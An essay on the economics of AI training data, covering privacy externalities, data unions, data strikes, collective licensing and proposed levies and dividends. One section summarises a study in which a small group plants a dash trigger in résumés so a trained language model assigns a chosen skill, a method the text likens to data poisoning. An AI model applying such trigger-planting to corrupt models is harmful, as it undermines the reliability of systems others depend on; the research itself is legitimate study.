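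Data markets can do harm even when people's data is only weakly correlated. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two communities of ten people. Members of the first value their privacy at 0.9, slightly less than their data is worth to the platform, and members of the second value theirs at more than 1. If the correlation is 0.05 within each community and 0.1 between them, the paper's formula implies that shutting the market down would leave people better off overall once the value the second community places on privacy passes about 3.5.

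### Why a second buyer doesn't fix the price

When two platforms compete in the model, people choose which one to join as well as whether to share their data. Prices can rise somewhat, because similar people may join different platforms, and each platform then learns less about its users from people like them. But the market remains inefficient and can be worse than under a monopoly.

The slides show both possibilities with two people. If Eli values his privacy very highly, competition helps him, because he and Dana join different platforms and her data no longer reveals information about him. If he values it at less than 1, competition is harmful. Both still share their data, but neither platform can use one person's data to predict the other, and those predictions would have been worth more than the lost privacy. In the general model, people also lose some of the benefit of being on the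 same service as everyone else.

Eli's data is cheap because Dana's is already available, and a rival bidder doesn't change that. Competition raises prices in this model only by splitting similar people between buyers, which can't happen with text on the open web because every lab can copy all of it. Labs do have to compete for material with no close substitute, such as a live feed or a closed archive, so a second bidder should matter more there.

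### What a trusted intermediary could do

Acemoglu and colleagues propose putting a mediator between people and the platform to "decorrelate" their data. Everyone gives their data to the mediator, including those who don't want to sell. The mediator then removes from each seller's data whatever would help predict the people who refused to sell, and passes the rest to the platform.

With Dana and Eli at a correlation of 0.9, the mediator would send the platform Dana's figure minus 0.9 times Eli's. The result is unrelated to Eli's figure, so he sells nothing and loses no privacy. It removes only 19% of the platform's uncertainty about Dana, and the platform pays her 0.095. She got the same price without the mediator, but her privacy loss falls from 0.5 to 0.095. Dana, Eli and the platform together have a small gain instead of a loss of 0.5.

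The paper's claim that decorrelation leaves the information about sellers unchanged is true if everyone sells, but it can't be true when Dana sells alone, because most of what predicts her also predicts Eli. Protecting people who refuse therefore means the platform learns less about people who agree.

The method also needs a mediator whom everyone trusts completely, a problem Acemoglu and colleagues leave aside. They also consider taxing data sales. A separate tax for each person could produce the ideal result, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy. A uniform tax would need far less information, but it could block useful sales along with harmful ones.

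### When sharing helps other people

Data about one person can also benefit others. A driver whose phone reports a traffic jam helps the drivers behind. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) allows for both harm and benefit in a model with consumers, a data broker and a company selling a product. Each consumer has only a rough idea of how much they would like the product, and the broker buys these impressions and pools them. The pooled data helps consumers judge how much they would like the product, much as recommendations do, but it also helps the company charge closer to the most they would pay.

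The broker has to compensate each consumer only for how their own disclosure affects them. It pays nothing for how that disclosure affects other people, or for how other people's data affects that consumer. As a result, the trades that make money for the broker are often different from the trades that do good. If consumers already know their own tastes well and those tastes are similar, they learn little from pooled data while the company learns a lot. The broker can buy the data for almost nothing and profit from a trade that hurts consumers. If their tastes differ but they make the same mistakes in judging the product, pooling would help them, but it doesn't happen because the broker would lose money on it. A market with very cheap data can therefore have too little sharing as well as too much.

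The gap between what data is worth and what people are paid for it widens as the number of consumers grows, and in a large enough market the broker keeps the whole value of the information. The broker may also add the same random error to everyone's reports. The error makes the data less useful to the company, but it also makes the reports more alike, so the broker can buy them for less. When consumers are similar, the broker prefers to remove their names and sell only market-wide information, which protects them from personalized prices but does not raise their pay.

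People say they value privacy and then give up their data for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Even someone who cares a great deal about privacy will accept a small payment if other people's data has already revealed most of what a company wants to know. We therefore can't tell from the price how much people care, though some economists have taken low prices as evidence that they don't care much.

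### If consumers owned their data

Jones and Tonetti (2019) reach a much more favourable view of data markets in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They start from the fact that data is nonrival. In their example, software learns to diagnose skin cancer from labelled images. It would diagnose it better if trained on every patient in the country than on one hospital's patients, and no hospital would have to give up its images.

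In their model, companies make products from labour and data, and every purchase creates a new piece of data. Companies that own this data use all of it themselves and ignore their customers' privacy. They sell little of it, because rivals could use it to replace them. Consumers who own the data don't face this risk. They weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many companies. The results below come from the paper's main numerical example, where welfare combines consumption and privacy.

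| Arrangement | Share used by the company that collected it | Share used by other companies | Welfare, as % of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Companies own the data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Selling data is illegal | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Jones and Tonetti warn that this is an illustration, not a measurement of the US economy. They based their value for the importance of data partly on what they call a "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. The ranking of the first two ownership rules is fairly robust. Across a wide range of assumptions about privacy and competition, consumer ownership was usually better than company ownership and never more than 0.7% worse. The very low figure for a ban on sales depends on a stronger assumption, that every company's data is equally useful to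 every other company. Without sales, each company learns only from its own customers, so the economy loses the benefit of pooling data.

Consumers gain mainly from many companies using the same data, rather than from being paid. Companies know that their customers can resell the data from each purchase, so they raise prices by about 4.8%, which matches consumers' income from data as a share of output.

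Jones and Tonetti's model is more favorable to markets than that of Acemoglu and colleagues, mostly because of what it leaves out. In their model, a consumer's loss of privacy depends only on how much of their own data companies use, not on what other people's data reveals about them, so nobody is in Eli's position. Jones and Tonetti also chose to leave out companies using data to charge some customers more. The two papers are compatible, because Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the market gives the best result when the correlation between Dana and Eli is zero. Which paper is the better guide depends on how much people's data overlaps.

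In one experiment, a majority of MIT students gave up the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Jones and Tonetti took this result into account but still assumed a large harm from lost privacy, equal to 10% of consumption if every company had all of a person's data. The addresses belonged to the friends, so the experiment is a better example of an externality than of indifference to privacy.

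Nonrivalry pushes prices down even when privacy isn't a concern. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti note that a perfectly competitive market for a nonrival good has no equilibrium with a positive, finite amount of sales. A copy costs nothing to make, so competing sellers would undercut each other until the price reached zero, and at that price every buyer would want everything. To avoid this, their model has a single intermediary that earns no profit because others could replace it at any time. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists near-costless copying among the main differences between data and land, labour or capital. Any buyer could also resell the data, and contracts can prevent this only if someone enforces them.

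### The buyer who has to look first

Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in his 1962 essay *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

Training data is an especially bad case, because the surest way to find out how much a collection of text improves a model is to train on it. Meta planned to use pirated books to decide which licences were worth buying, which was possible only because it already had the books. Text on the public web isn't secret, so writers have something to sell only if copyright law or a technical block stops AI companies from using it freely.

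Large sellers have ways around this. A publisher with 100,000 titles can give a lab a few hundred as a sample, under a contract that says what the lab may do with them, and the lab can judge the rest from the sample. Someone selling one essay can't offer a useful sample without giving away much of the essay, and the sale is too small to justify paying a lawyer to write the contract or to sue if the lab breaks it. A lab that buys small items unseen will tend to offer what an average item is worth, so a careful writer gets the same price as a careless one.

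### What happened when Europeans could opt out

Evidence on data externalities is harder to find than theory. In 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began requiring companies to get people's consent before tracking them online. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, used this change to study how people who keep sharing their data are affected when others stop. They describe their study as the first to identify privacy externalities in real data.

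Aridor and colleagues used data from a company that works with many of the largest online travel agencies. The company predicts whether a visitor to a travel site is about to buy, and shows ads for other agencies to those who probably won't. It recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and it can't store one for a visitor who refuses consent. The researchers compared major European countries with countries that had no such law, before and after it took effect. If both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between their changes is the effect of the law.

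The number of cookies fell by about 12.5%. The remaining visitors became about 8% more trackable, meaning that the company saw a larger share of them again over a given period. Aridor and colleagues suggest two reasons for this increase. People who cared about privacy used to delete their cookies or browse in private mode, so each visit looked like a new person. After the law they could refuse tracking instead, which removed these false identities from the data. People who rarely used a site may also have been less willing to consent.

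This externality works in the opposite direction from the one in the theory. Dana exposes Eli by sharing, but here the people who opted out exposed those who stayed, because the noise in their data had unintentionally hidden everyone else.

Ad clicks and revenue fell immediately. Advertisers then bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant. The company's predictions of who would buy didn't become significantly worse either. These findings fit the idea that a company can lose many people's data without much harm to its business, but they don't prove it. The estimated effect on revenue was still negative, and the study covers one company in one industry, at a time when some websites were ignoring the law. One person who kept deleting cookies could also account for many of them, so a 12.5% fall in cookies doesn't mean the company lost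 one person in eight.

Aridor and colleagues couldn't study data prices because the company didn't pay visitors. Advertisers bid more for the visitors who stayed, but those visitors got none of the money. The prediction that data prices fall as people become more alike still needs to be tested in a market where people are paid.

Data about similar things doesn't always overlap much, so data on one item can be a poor substitute for data on another. Jones and Tonetti cite research by Bajari and colleagues, who found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as the company collected more weeks of data about it, but forecasts for a category barely improved as the number of products in it grew.

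### From personal data to books and pictures

The privacy models apply most directly to what people type into chatbots, and to voice recordings, faces and medical records. A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a brother's drinking also shares data about the brother. People who contribute novels and photographs mainly stand to lose income, because a model trained on their work may compete with it.

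Much of the argument still holds if we replace the platform that predicts Eli with an image generator that competes with him. If thousands of illustrators with similar styles have already supplied their pictures, the generator will take some of Eli's customers whether or not he adds his own. Refusing protects little of his income, so he might accept a small fee, even if the illustrators together lose far more than they are paid. This kind of harm also reaches people who never agreed to sell their data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that traffic at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. It also cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries drew readers away from the publishers whose pages they summarised.

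The argument is weaker for work that nothing else resembles. A chatbot that has never seen an obscure biography can't recount it in detail, so the biographer's refusal to sell still gives some protection. A company can predict Eli fairly well from Dana's data, but a lab that wants a particular newspaper's archive can't get it from other newspapers. Ordinary prose has plenty of substitutes, which is why one book made so little difference in the scaling-law example.

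Acemoglu and colleagues treat data as something people already have, but creative work has to be made. Dai and colleagues ask how much effort creators will put into new work if an AI company buys it. They find that even with strong copyright and no bargaining costs, a dominant AI company pays creators too little to encourage the best amount of effort. In their model, overlap between creators' work doesn't increase the total shortfall, because the company already allows for it when setting prices, but it does affect who bears the shortfall. The most original creators bear the most because the company prefers representative data, an effect Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty".

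The penalty is a gap between what original creators are paid and what would be best for society, so they could still be paid more than everyone else. The result is theoretical, and Microsoft's licence with HarperCollins shows that at least some buyers pay well for chosen material. It also assumes a buyer with a lot of market power, so the shortfall could be smaller where several labs bid for the same archive.

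A creator can have leverage when the buyer can't do without their data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, like a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on both creators' work. A creator who earns too little leaves and takes their training data with them. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the weaker creator from leaving by pricing their pictures low enough to sell. If it must pay creators a share of the AI's revenue, that share is enough to keep the weaker creator on the platform. The platform then raises the price of creators' pictures, and the weaker creator sells none, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

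Both creators still end up with more money, and consumers end up worse off. This outcome depends on there being only two creators and on the AI earning nothing without them. A general-purpose lab has billions of pages, so one illustrator who leaves has no leverage over it. But the result does show that paying for data can speed up the loss of sales that contributors want compensation for.

That loss is hard to measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares it with AI's energy and water use, which is easier to trace. For creative work, someone would have to establish how much of it a system used and how the effects were spread across many people. The GDPR study could count cookies before and after a legal change, but it isn't as simple to count the commissions that illustrators didn't get.

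Commissioned data mostly avoids this problem because, unlike a blog post that already exists, it has a minimum price. A doctor who writes model answers for a lab gives up an hour of work, and that hour costs the same however many other doctors have already sold theirs. The lab may need fewer answers as it collects more, but it can't get the next one for less than the doctor will accept for the time.

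## What would change if contributors bargained together?

Dana and Eli could have got a better price by agreeing beforehand to refuse. Collective bargaining would let contributors who have never met make that kind of agreement through an organisation that can grant or withhold all their data together.

### From small payments to data unions

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined a web on which people earn money from their posts and other contributions to online culture. In 2018 Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors published *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*. The paper complains that companies treat user data as capital that they create by watching willing people, and ignore the users' part in making it. It argues that if companies treated data at least partly as labour, users would have a reason to supply it and would share in the gains.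 Lanier and his co-authors expected resistance from "data monopsonists", the dominant buyers that had profited from free data, and hoped competition, regulation or a movement of data workers would counterbalance them.

That same year Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner compared data work to "women's work", which people had also taken for granted, and proposed data unions. A union could threaten to pull all its members' data at once, which no single user can do.

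*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) extends the idea from app users to people who produce information for a living, such as journalists, researchers and artists. Nick Vincent is the computer scientist who objected to Meta measuring the value of books one at a time. Matthew Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, a non-profit that Weyl founded.

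### Why a group might get a better price

A monopsonist is a buyer with so few rivals that its own purchases move the price. Suppose one lab is the only buyer of recorded speech in a minority language, and each extra hour is worth $40 to it. At $10 an hour, speakers will record a total of 10 hours a week. The lab has to offer $20 an hour to get 20 hours and $30 to get 30, and it pays everyone the same rate. It stops at 20 hours, which cost $400, because a 21st hour would raise everyone's rate to $21 and the total to $441. That extra hour would cost the lab $41, which is more than the $40 it is worth.

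Now the speakers form a union and refuse to record for less than $30 an hour. The lab can no longer lower the hourly rate by buying less, so it takes all 30 hours on offer. The speakers earn $900 instead of $400. The lab gets more data, though its gain drops from $400 to $300. If the union asked for more than $40 an hour, the lab would buy nothing.

A union can raise pay and supply together only if the buyer is dominant and the sellers can still produce more. The market for licences is only somewhat concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were the buyers in 33 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues listed. For text that already exists, such as forum posts from 2015, a union can move money to contributors, and perhaps encourage them to keep writing, but it can't increase the amount of that text.

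Another version of the argument doesn't need a dominant buyer. *Is Data Labor?* (Jonker, *Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2025) starts from the weak position of the individual user. A platform loses almost nothing when one user leaves, while the user loses a service that holds their files and connects them to friends. The terms are also open-ended, because the platform can find new uses for the data years later, much as an employer can find new tasks for an employee. Both problems would remain with ten platforms instead of one. Jonker therefore doubts that breaking up big platforms would help users much, which fits the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that a second buyer doesn't correct the price.

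Vincent, Prewitt and Li make the most ambitious case for bargaining together. They argue that because information is easy to copy, societies have always had to support its production by means such as copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopoly. Authors also had some accidental protection, because extracting the useful parts of a large body of text was hard work. AI makes that easy, so the value of public information goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it, and people have less reason to publish. Even volunteers may stop if they see that their work mainly strengthens a few companies. In the extreme case, the three fear a "capital singularity", in which returns and power concentrate in a few actors or a single one.

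That last step is speculation, unsupported by a model or data. The earlier steps are mostly standard economics, and they explain what a bargaining body would be for. At present, information is either secret or open to everyone. A trusted representative could instead release it to particular buyers on agreed terms.

### What would be on the table

A group that sells all its members' data at one price stops them from undercutting each other, but it needs to know roughly what the data is worth. The lab has an advantage because it can test the data's value. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want researchers to give contributors better estimates of their own and systems that hold data in escrow while buyers inspect it.

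Contributors also want to negotiate limits on what labs build with their data. A group of patients might let a lab use their scans to train a diagnostic tool but not to set insurance premiums. Such a limit would have little effect unless the lab had to report which models it trained on the data, so the contract would also require this reporting.

A collective could also ask for later payments that rise with use or revenue, instead of the usual flat fee. Jia and colleagues argue that a lump sum leaves contributors with no financial reason to keep the data accurate, maintain consent records or watch for misuse.

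Contributors who bargain together could form a union or a trust. In Jonker's account, a union represents people in their ongoing dealings with a platform. A trust looks after a body of data and has a legal duty to the people the data concerns, but it does not have to give its members a vote.

### Is data really labour?

The main objection in Jonker's article is that most contributions of data don't fit everyday ideas about work. We give work priority over other activities, and we think it takes effort and deserves pay. A professional *Call of Duty* player can put off the family dinner to practise a manoeuvre, but an investment analyst playing the same game can't put it off by claiming to be busy. Similarly, a professor who types a query into a search engine is working for a university, but few people would say the professor is also working for the search company.

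Jonker accepts this as an explanation of why the idea sounds odd, but not as a reason to reject it. The same intuitions led people to overlook housework and care as work. Labour law exists largely because workers bargain from a weak position. If people who supply data are in a similar position, similar protections make sense whatever we call the activity. Jonker gives the same reply to the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff, who holds that users' data can't be labour because nobody pays for it.

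Others would treat contributors as investors, who need information more than they need a union. Jonker replies that shareholders lack information because they have to leave the running of a company to its managers, whereas users lack it because they were too weak to insist on it. Europe's cookie notices gave people more information, but people still clicked "accept". Jonker also thinks that giving everyone ownership of their own data wouldn't help much, since people acting alone would sell it for little or give it away. This directly challenges the case for consumer ownership, which did very well in Jones and Tonetti's model.

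Much of labour law rests on the fact that most people have to sell their labour to live. The comparison between contributing data and labour is weakest on this point, because someone who refuses a platform's terms loses a service, which is unpleasant but rarely ruinous. The comparison has a different problem for novelists and reporters. What they do is plainly work, but the lab never hired them, so calling it labour doesn't show that the lab owes them wages. It does support the more modest claim that they should be free to organise.

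To bargain together, contributors have to know that they are contributing. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, define data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This includes work that people don't know they are doing, such as labelling pictures to pass a "prove you're human" test. People who can see their contribution have sometimes won concessions. Reddit's volunteer moderators negotiated together for better moderation tools, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a shared site called Turkopticon to improve their conditions.

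### What happens when people withhold data

A union's threat to strike is only as strong as the damage the strike would do. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender using two public sets of ratings from the site MovieLens, one with a million ratings by 6,040 people and one twenty times larger. They removed the ratings of a random group of users, retrained the system and checked how many of the films people liked still appeared at the top of their lists. Strikers kept using the service but got generic recommendations, because the system no longer had their ratings. They repeated each strike up to 250 times with different users.

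With the smaller set, the full system found 77.4% of the films people liked, and a system with no personal data found about 76%. The gap is small because most people rate most films highly, but companies value it. Netflix has estimated that personalisation is worth $1 billion in revenue. A strike by 30% of users cut the full system's figure to 76.7%, halving the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% reduced the system's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999. A boycott by 30%, in which people also stopped using the service, cut the share of liked films it found to 53.9%.

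Strikes did less damage in the larger dataset. A strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit, mostly because the strikers gave up their own personal recommendations. Everyone else lost only 4.2%, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. It took a strike by 77% of users to harm non-strikers as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset.

A film fan who goes on strike by withholding ratings from a recommendation service makes the product worse for at least one customer, the fan. A blogger who withholds old posts from a language model's training data still gets the same chatbot as everybody else, so the blogger's strike can work only through its effect on other people, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

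Strikes by narrow groups did better. When half of the horror fans struck, the other horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as the rest of the users. For under-18s, the ratio was nine. The effect tended to be larger for groups with unusual tastes, but this link depended on a few outliers and disappeared in a statistical test that gives outliers less weight.

### What happens when people alter data

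In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups that keep supplying data but change it to make a company's model do something the group wants. They took nearly 30,000 résumés from a marketplace for freelancers and trained a small language model to tag each one with up to ten computing skills. Some of the freelancers in the experiment inserted an unusual dash after every twentieth word of their résumé and changed its tag to a chosen skill. The group succeeded if the trained model tagged any résumé containing the dash with that skill.

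In theory, when the company trains its model as well as possible, the success rate is at least

1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) ÷ α

Here α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. Δ is the probability of the most likely rival tag on marked résumés minus the probability of the chosen tag, so it can't exceed 1. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 already has the mark, a group that contributes 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. The group can be this small because so few other résumés contain the mark.

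Over more than 2,000 training runs, the results followed the theory closely:

| What people did | Share taking part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted their film ratings (1 million ratings) | 30% of users | Half of the benefit of personalisation lost |
| Deleted their film ratings (20 million ratings) | 30% of users | 37% of the benefit lost |
| Changed résumé text and tag | Under 0.5%, or fewer than 125 résumés | Model reliably gave marked résumés the chosen skill |
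| Changed résumé text only | About 10% of résumés with that skill, or 1–5% of all | Model included the chosen skill, but not reliably as its top choice |

Changing only the text is the realistic case, because freelancers don't usually control the tags. Altering data still takes a much smaller group than withholding it, but it has a different effect. The freelancers taught the model one behavior and left its other abilities unchanged. The method is closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to corrupt a model, although Hardt and colleagues present theirs as legitimate self-interest. A group that wants to sell a lab reliable data would have trouble threatening to tamper with it.

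Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, proposed that users could also put pressure on a company by giving their data to a competitor. Contributors could do this to a lab they dislike without any supporting law, provided there is a competitor they prefer.

### Would the members stick together?

Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* puts 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million people. Vincent, Hecht and Sen thought 30% participation was realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28–35% of consumers had ever boycotted or favoured a product for political reasons. But avoiding a brand once is much easier than joining 55 million others in a simultaneous strike.

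Hardt and colleagues give a simple model of the choice to join. Suppose a group that makes up a share α of the population wins a benefit S(α) for each member, joining costs c, and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit without paying. Joining is worth it when

S(α) − c > γ × S(α), or S(α) > c ÷ (1 − γ)

If joining costs $20 and outsiders get half the benefit members get, no rational person will join until the group wins more than $40 per member. If outsiders get nine-tenths, the group has to win more than $200 per member. If they get the full benefit, no group is large enough to make joining worthwhile. Once a group passes the threshold, it keeps growing without further help, so a sponsor could get it started by covering the early members' costs.

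A group's demands affect how much reason people have to join it. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018), a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog, lists demands that strikers put to Facebook, including monthly audits and a higher minimum age. These would have helped every user, including those who didn't strike. A licence fee that goes only to members gives people a better reason to join.

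When contributors license their data as a group, an outsider can undercut them by selling to the lab for slightly less. The biggest sellers get the best offers, so they have the most reason to leave the group. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* had ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Buyers can also approach a group's members directly. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been expanding a scheme that pays individual publishers according to the value of their content. A publisher that needs money now may prefer Google's payment to a better price that depends on everyone else holding out.

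Even a united group can't take back what labs have already copied. In *Data Leverage* (2020), Vincent, Hecht and their co-authors wrote that a strike's effect depends on how far the law can make companies retrain or delete their models. The simulations assumed that the strikers' old ratings would be removed from the system. European law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but Jonker points out that this doesn't help them coordinate, and that someone would still have to stop companies from secretly using data they claim to have deleted.

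A lab that turns down a collective's price may be able to buy even new articles from a scraping broker. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that the business of brokers such as Exa is worth about $1 billion. The security firm DataDome found that scraping by bots rose 185% in a year.

It may not need those articles anyway. Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's point that an AI needs only one enchilada recipe, however good the others are. In the scaling-law example, which uses the Chinchilla formula, withdrawing a random tenth of the text hurts a model only about 7% more than the sum of the members' marginal values. For half of the text the figure is about 50%, still far below the figure for nine-tenths. A general writers' union would therefore have to cover most of the web before its members gained much by bargaining together.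 A group made up of everyone who records a particular language, or every journal in one branch of medicine, could reach a similar share of its own field with a few hundred members. The horror fans' strike also suggests that smaller, specialized groups could bargain effectively.

Jia and colleagues suggest a matching service that would run small, cheap training tests to find which datasets together improve a model at a given task. The owners of those datasets would then sell them as a temporary union. Nobody yet knows whether results from small tests hold for large models across different kinds of data.

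### The antitrust obstacle

American law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices in almost all cases. Employees' unions have had an exemption since 1914, but it doesn't generally cover freelance writers, photographers or publishing companies, because they count as businesses selling to a customer. Vincent, Prewitt and Li think this may be the most basic obstacle to collective bargaining, since fear of prosecution could stop contributors from organising. They want the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to issue guidance, or a formal "safe harbor", stating that joint bargaining over data is lawful. State governments might also be able to shield bargaining groups, under a doctrine that protects arrangements a state has authorised.

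Songwriters already bargain together through ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs for broadcast and public performance. Each sells access to its whole catalogue in a single licence. Their court-supervised agreements with the Justice Department leave songwriters free to license their songs directly, and let a judge set the fee if a society and a licensee can't agree. That freedom keeps the societies legal, but a group's threat to withhold work is weak when its members can sell that work themselves.

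A broader exemption has drawbacks. Vincent, Prewitt and Li concede in a footnote that organised contributors could become a cartel that harms the market. An exemption broad enough to cover freelancers would probably also let the largest publishers fix a price together, and publishers who already negotiate with labs on their own need the help least.

### What exists in 2026

Unions have won AI terms that protect their members' jobs and income, but from employers rather than AI labs. The contracts that ended Hollywood's 2023 strikes limit how studios can use AI and require performers' consent for digital replicas. At *Le Monde*, staff got a share of the paper's licence revenue.

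Collecting societies, which license many owners' works together and divide the fees, are adding AI licensing to their services. Publishers' Licensing Services, which does this for British publishers, now has a generative AI licensing service. GEMA, the German society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and won in a Munich court.

The largest new group is SPUR, which began with publishers in Britain. On 12 October 2026 the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news agency AFP joined, and it now has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). SPUR is working on ways to track how AI companies use articles and, according to Tobitt's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026), on common standards for licensing deals. Agreeing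 on standards carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a price, but it leaves each member to negotiate its own price, which is the hardest part of bargaining. The *Times* is also still pursuing its own lawsuit against OpenAI.

The Internet Licensing Collective comes closer to joint selling. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, paying for publishers' content in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The formula for dividing the money takes into account how much of a publisher's content the AI uses and whether it credits the source, according to the extract in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. An article used only to check a fact may earn less. The scheme is too new to have much of a payment record, and Yahoo isn't one of the labs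 that train the leading models.

The choice of AI search reflects a legal distinction between training and output. In the *Times* case, the Justice Department told the court that training on publishers' work is fair use, but conceded that an output reproducing the original might not be. If judges agree, a collective will have little power to withhold its members' work from training, but it will still be able to sell licenses for AI answers that reproduce that work.

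Unions for ordinary users have barely started. A Dutch one, the Datavakbond, launched in 2018, and developers have piloted software that lets people decide who can use their data. Neither has forced a large AI company to negotiate.

No voluntary collective has visibly changed what a leading lab trains on. The most effective joint action so far is the class action against Anthropic, which avoided several of the problems voluntary groups face. Eligible authors and publishers were members unless they opted out, so the lawyers didn't have to recruit them one by one. The settlement paid the same amount per title, so nobody could undercut anybody else, and a judge supervised the deal. But a class action over past piracy can't set a price for the data used to train future models.

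## How would a dividend, levy or compulsory licence work?

Governments could make AI companies pay without waiting for contributors to organise. A levy is a compulsory charge on labs, usually a percentage of revenue, paid into a common fund. A compulsory licence lets labs use works without asking if they pay a set fee. A data dividend pays the public, or the people who supplied the data, out of AI companies' revenue, profit or shares. The categories overlap, because a licence fee can be a percentage of revenue and a levy can pay for a dividend. The last proposal in the table fits none of them, because labs would train for free and pay only for the losses they caused.

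| Proposal | Who pays, and on what | Who receives the money | Can a contributor refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California data dividend, 2019 | Technology companies, on a base that nobody ever set | Californians | Never settled |
| US Senate bill, 2026 | AI companies with over $200 million a year in AI sales, in new shares equal to half the company | The US public | No |
| EU revenue levy, 2026 | Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU, as a percentage of that revenue | Creators, other rights holders, and institutions such as libraries | Only by putting work behind a paywall or other barrier |
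| Indian compulsory licence, 2025 | Developers, as a royalty that starts when they commercialise a model | Rights holders | No |
| Compensation for losses, 2026 | Labs whose models cost a creator more than a threshold amount | Creators who can prove the loss | No |

### A dividend without a formula

In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for a "data dividend" in the State of the State speech. Newsom argued that Californians' data belongs to them and has value, so they should share in the wealth that companies create from it. The speech left open who would pay and how the state would divide the money, and California never enacted a dividend.

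Later that year, Nick Vincent, Yichun Li, Renee Zha and Brent Hecht published *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, which worked on those gaps. They set out the decisions a dividend's designer would face and simulated several of them with well-known datasets and algorithms. Some decisions that looked harmless left the money concentrated among a few people, or left some demographic groups with much smaller payments than others.

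The choice of formula alone can change who gets paid. In the Shapley example, paying by marginal value would give Carla everything, while Shapley's rule would pay all three writers. Paying by the word would reward whoever writes the most.

A dividend that grew with the amount of personal data a person shared would give Dana another reason to sell data that exposes Eli. A flat payment to every resident would avoid both this problem and the argument over formulas, but it wouldn't depend on what anybody contributed.

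### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chose the flat-payment approach in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in shares. Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it later issued more shares to staff or investors, it would owe the Treasury the same number.

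The published summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

The $1,000 payment isn't guaranteed. Congress would decide how to spend the money and could put it into health care, education or housing instead. The fund also couldn't sell shares to raise cash. Sanders said the money would come from shareholder dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because a company normally pays the same dividend on each share of a given class, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year to deliver $350 billion to the fund,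 with the other half going to private shareholders.

Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, responds to worries about a crash by saying that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but its half would still lose value, and the annual payment would shrink.

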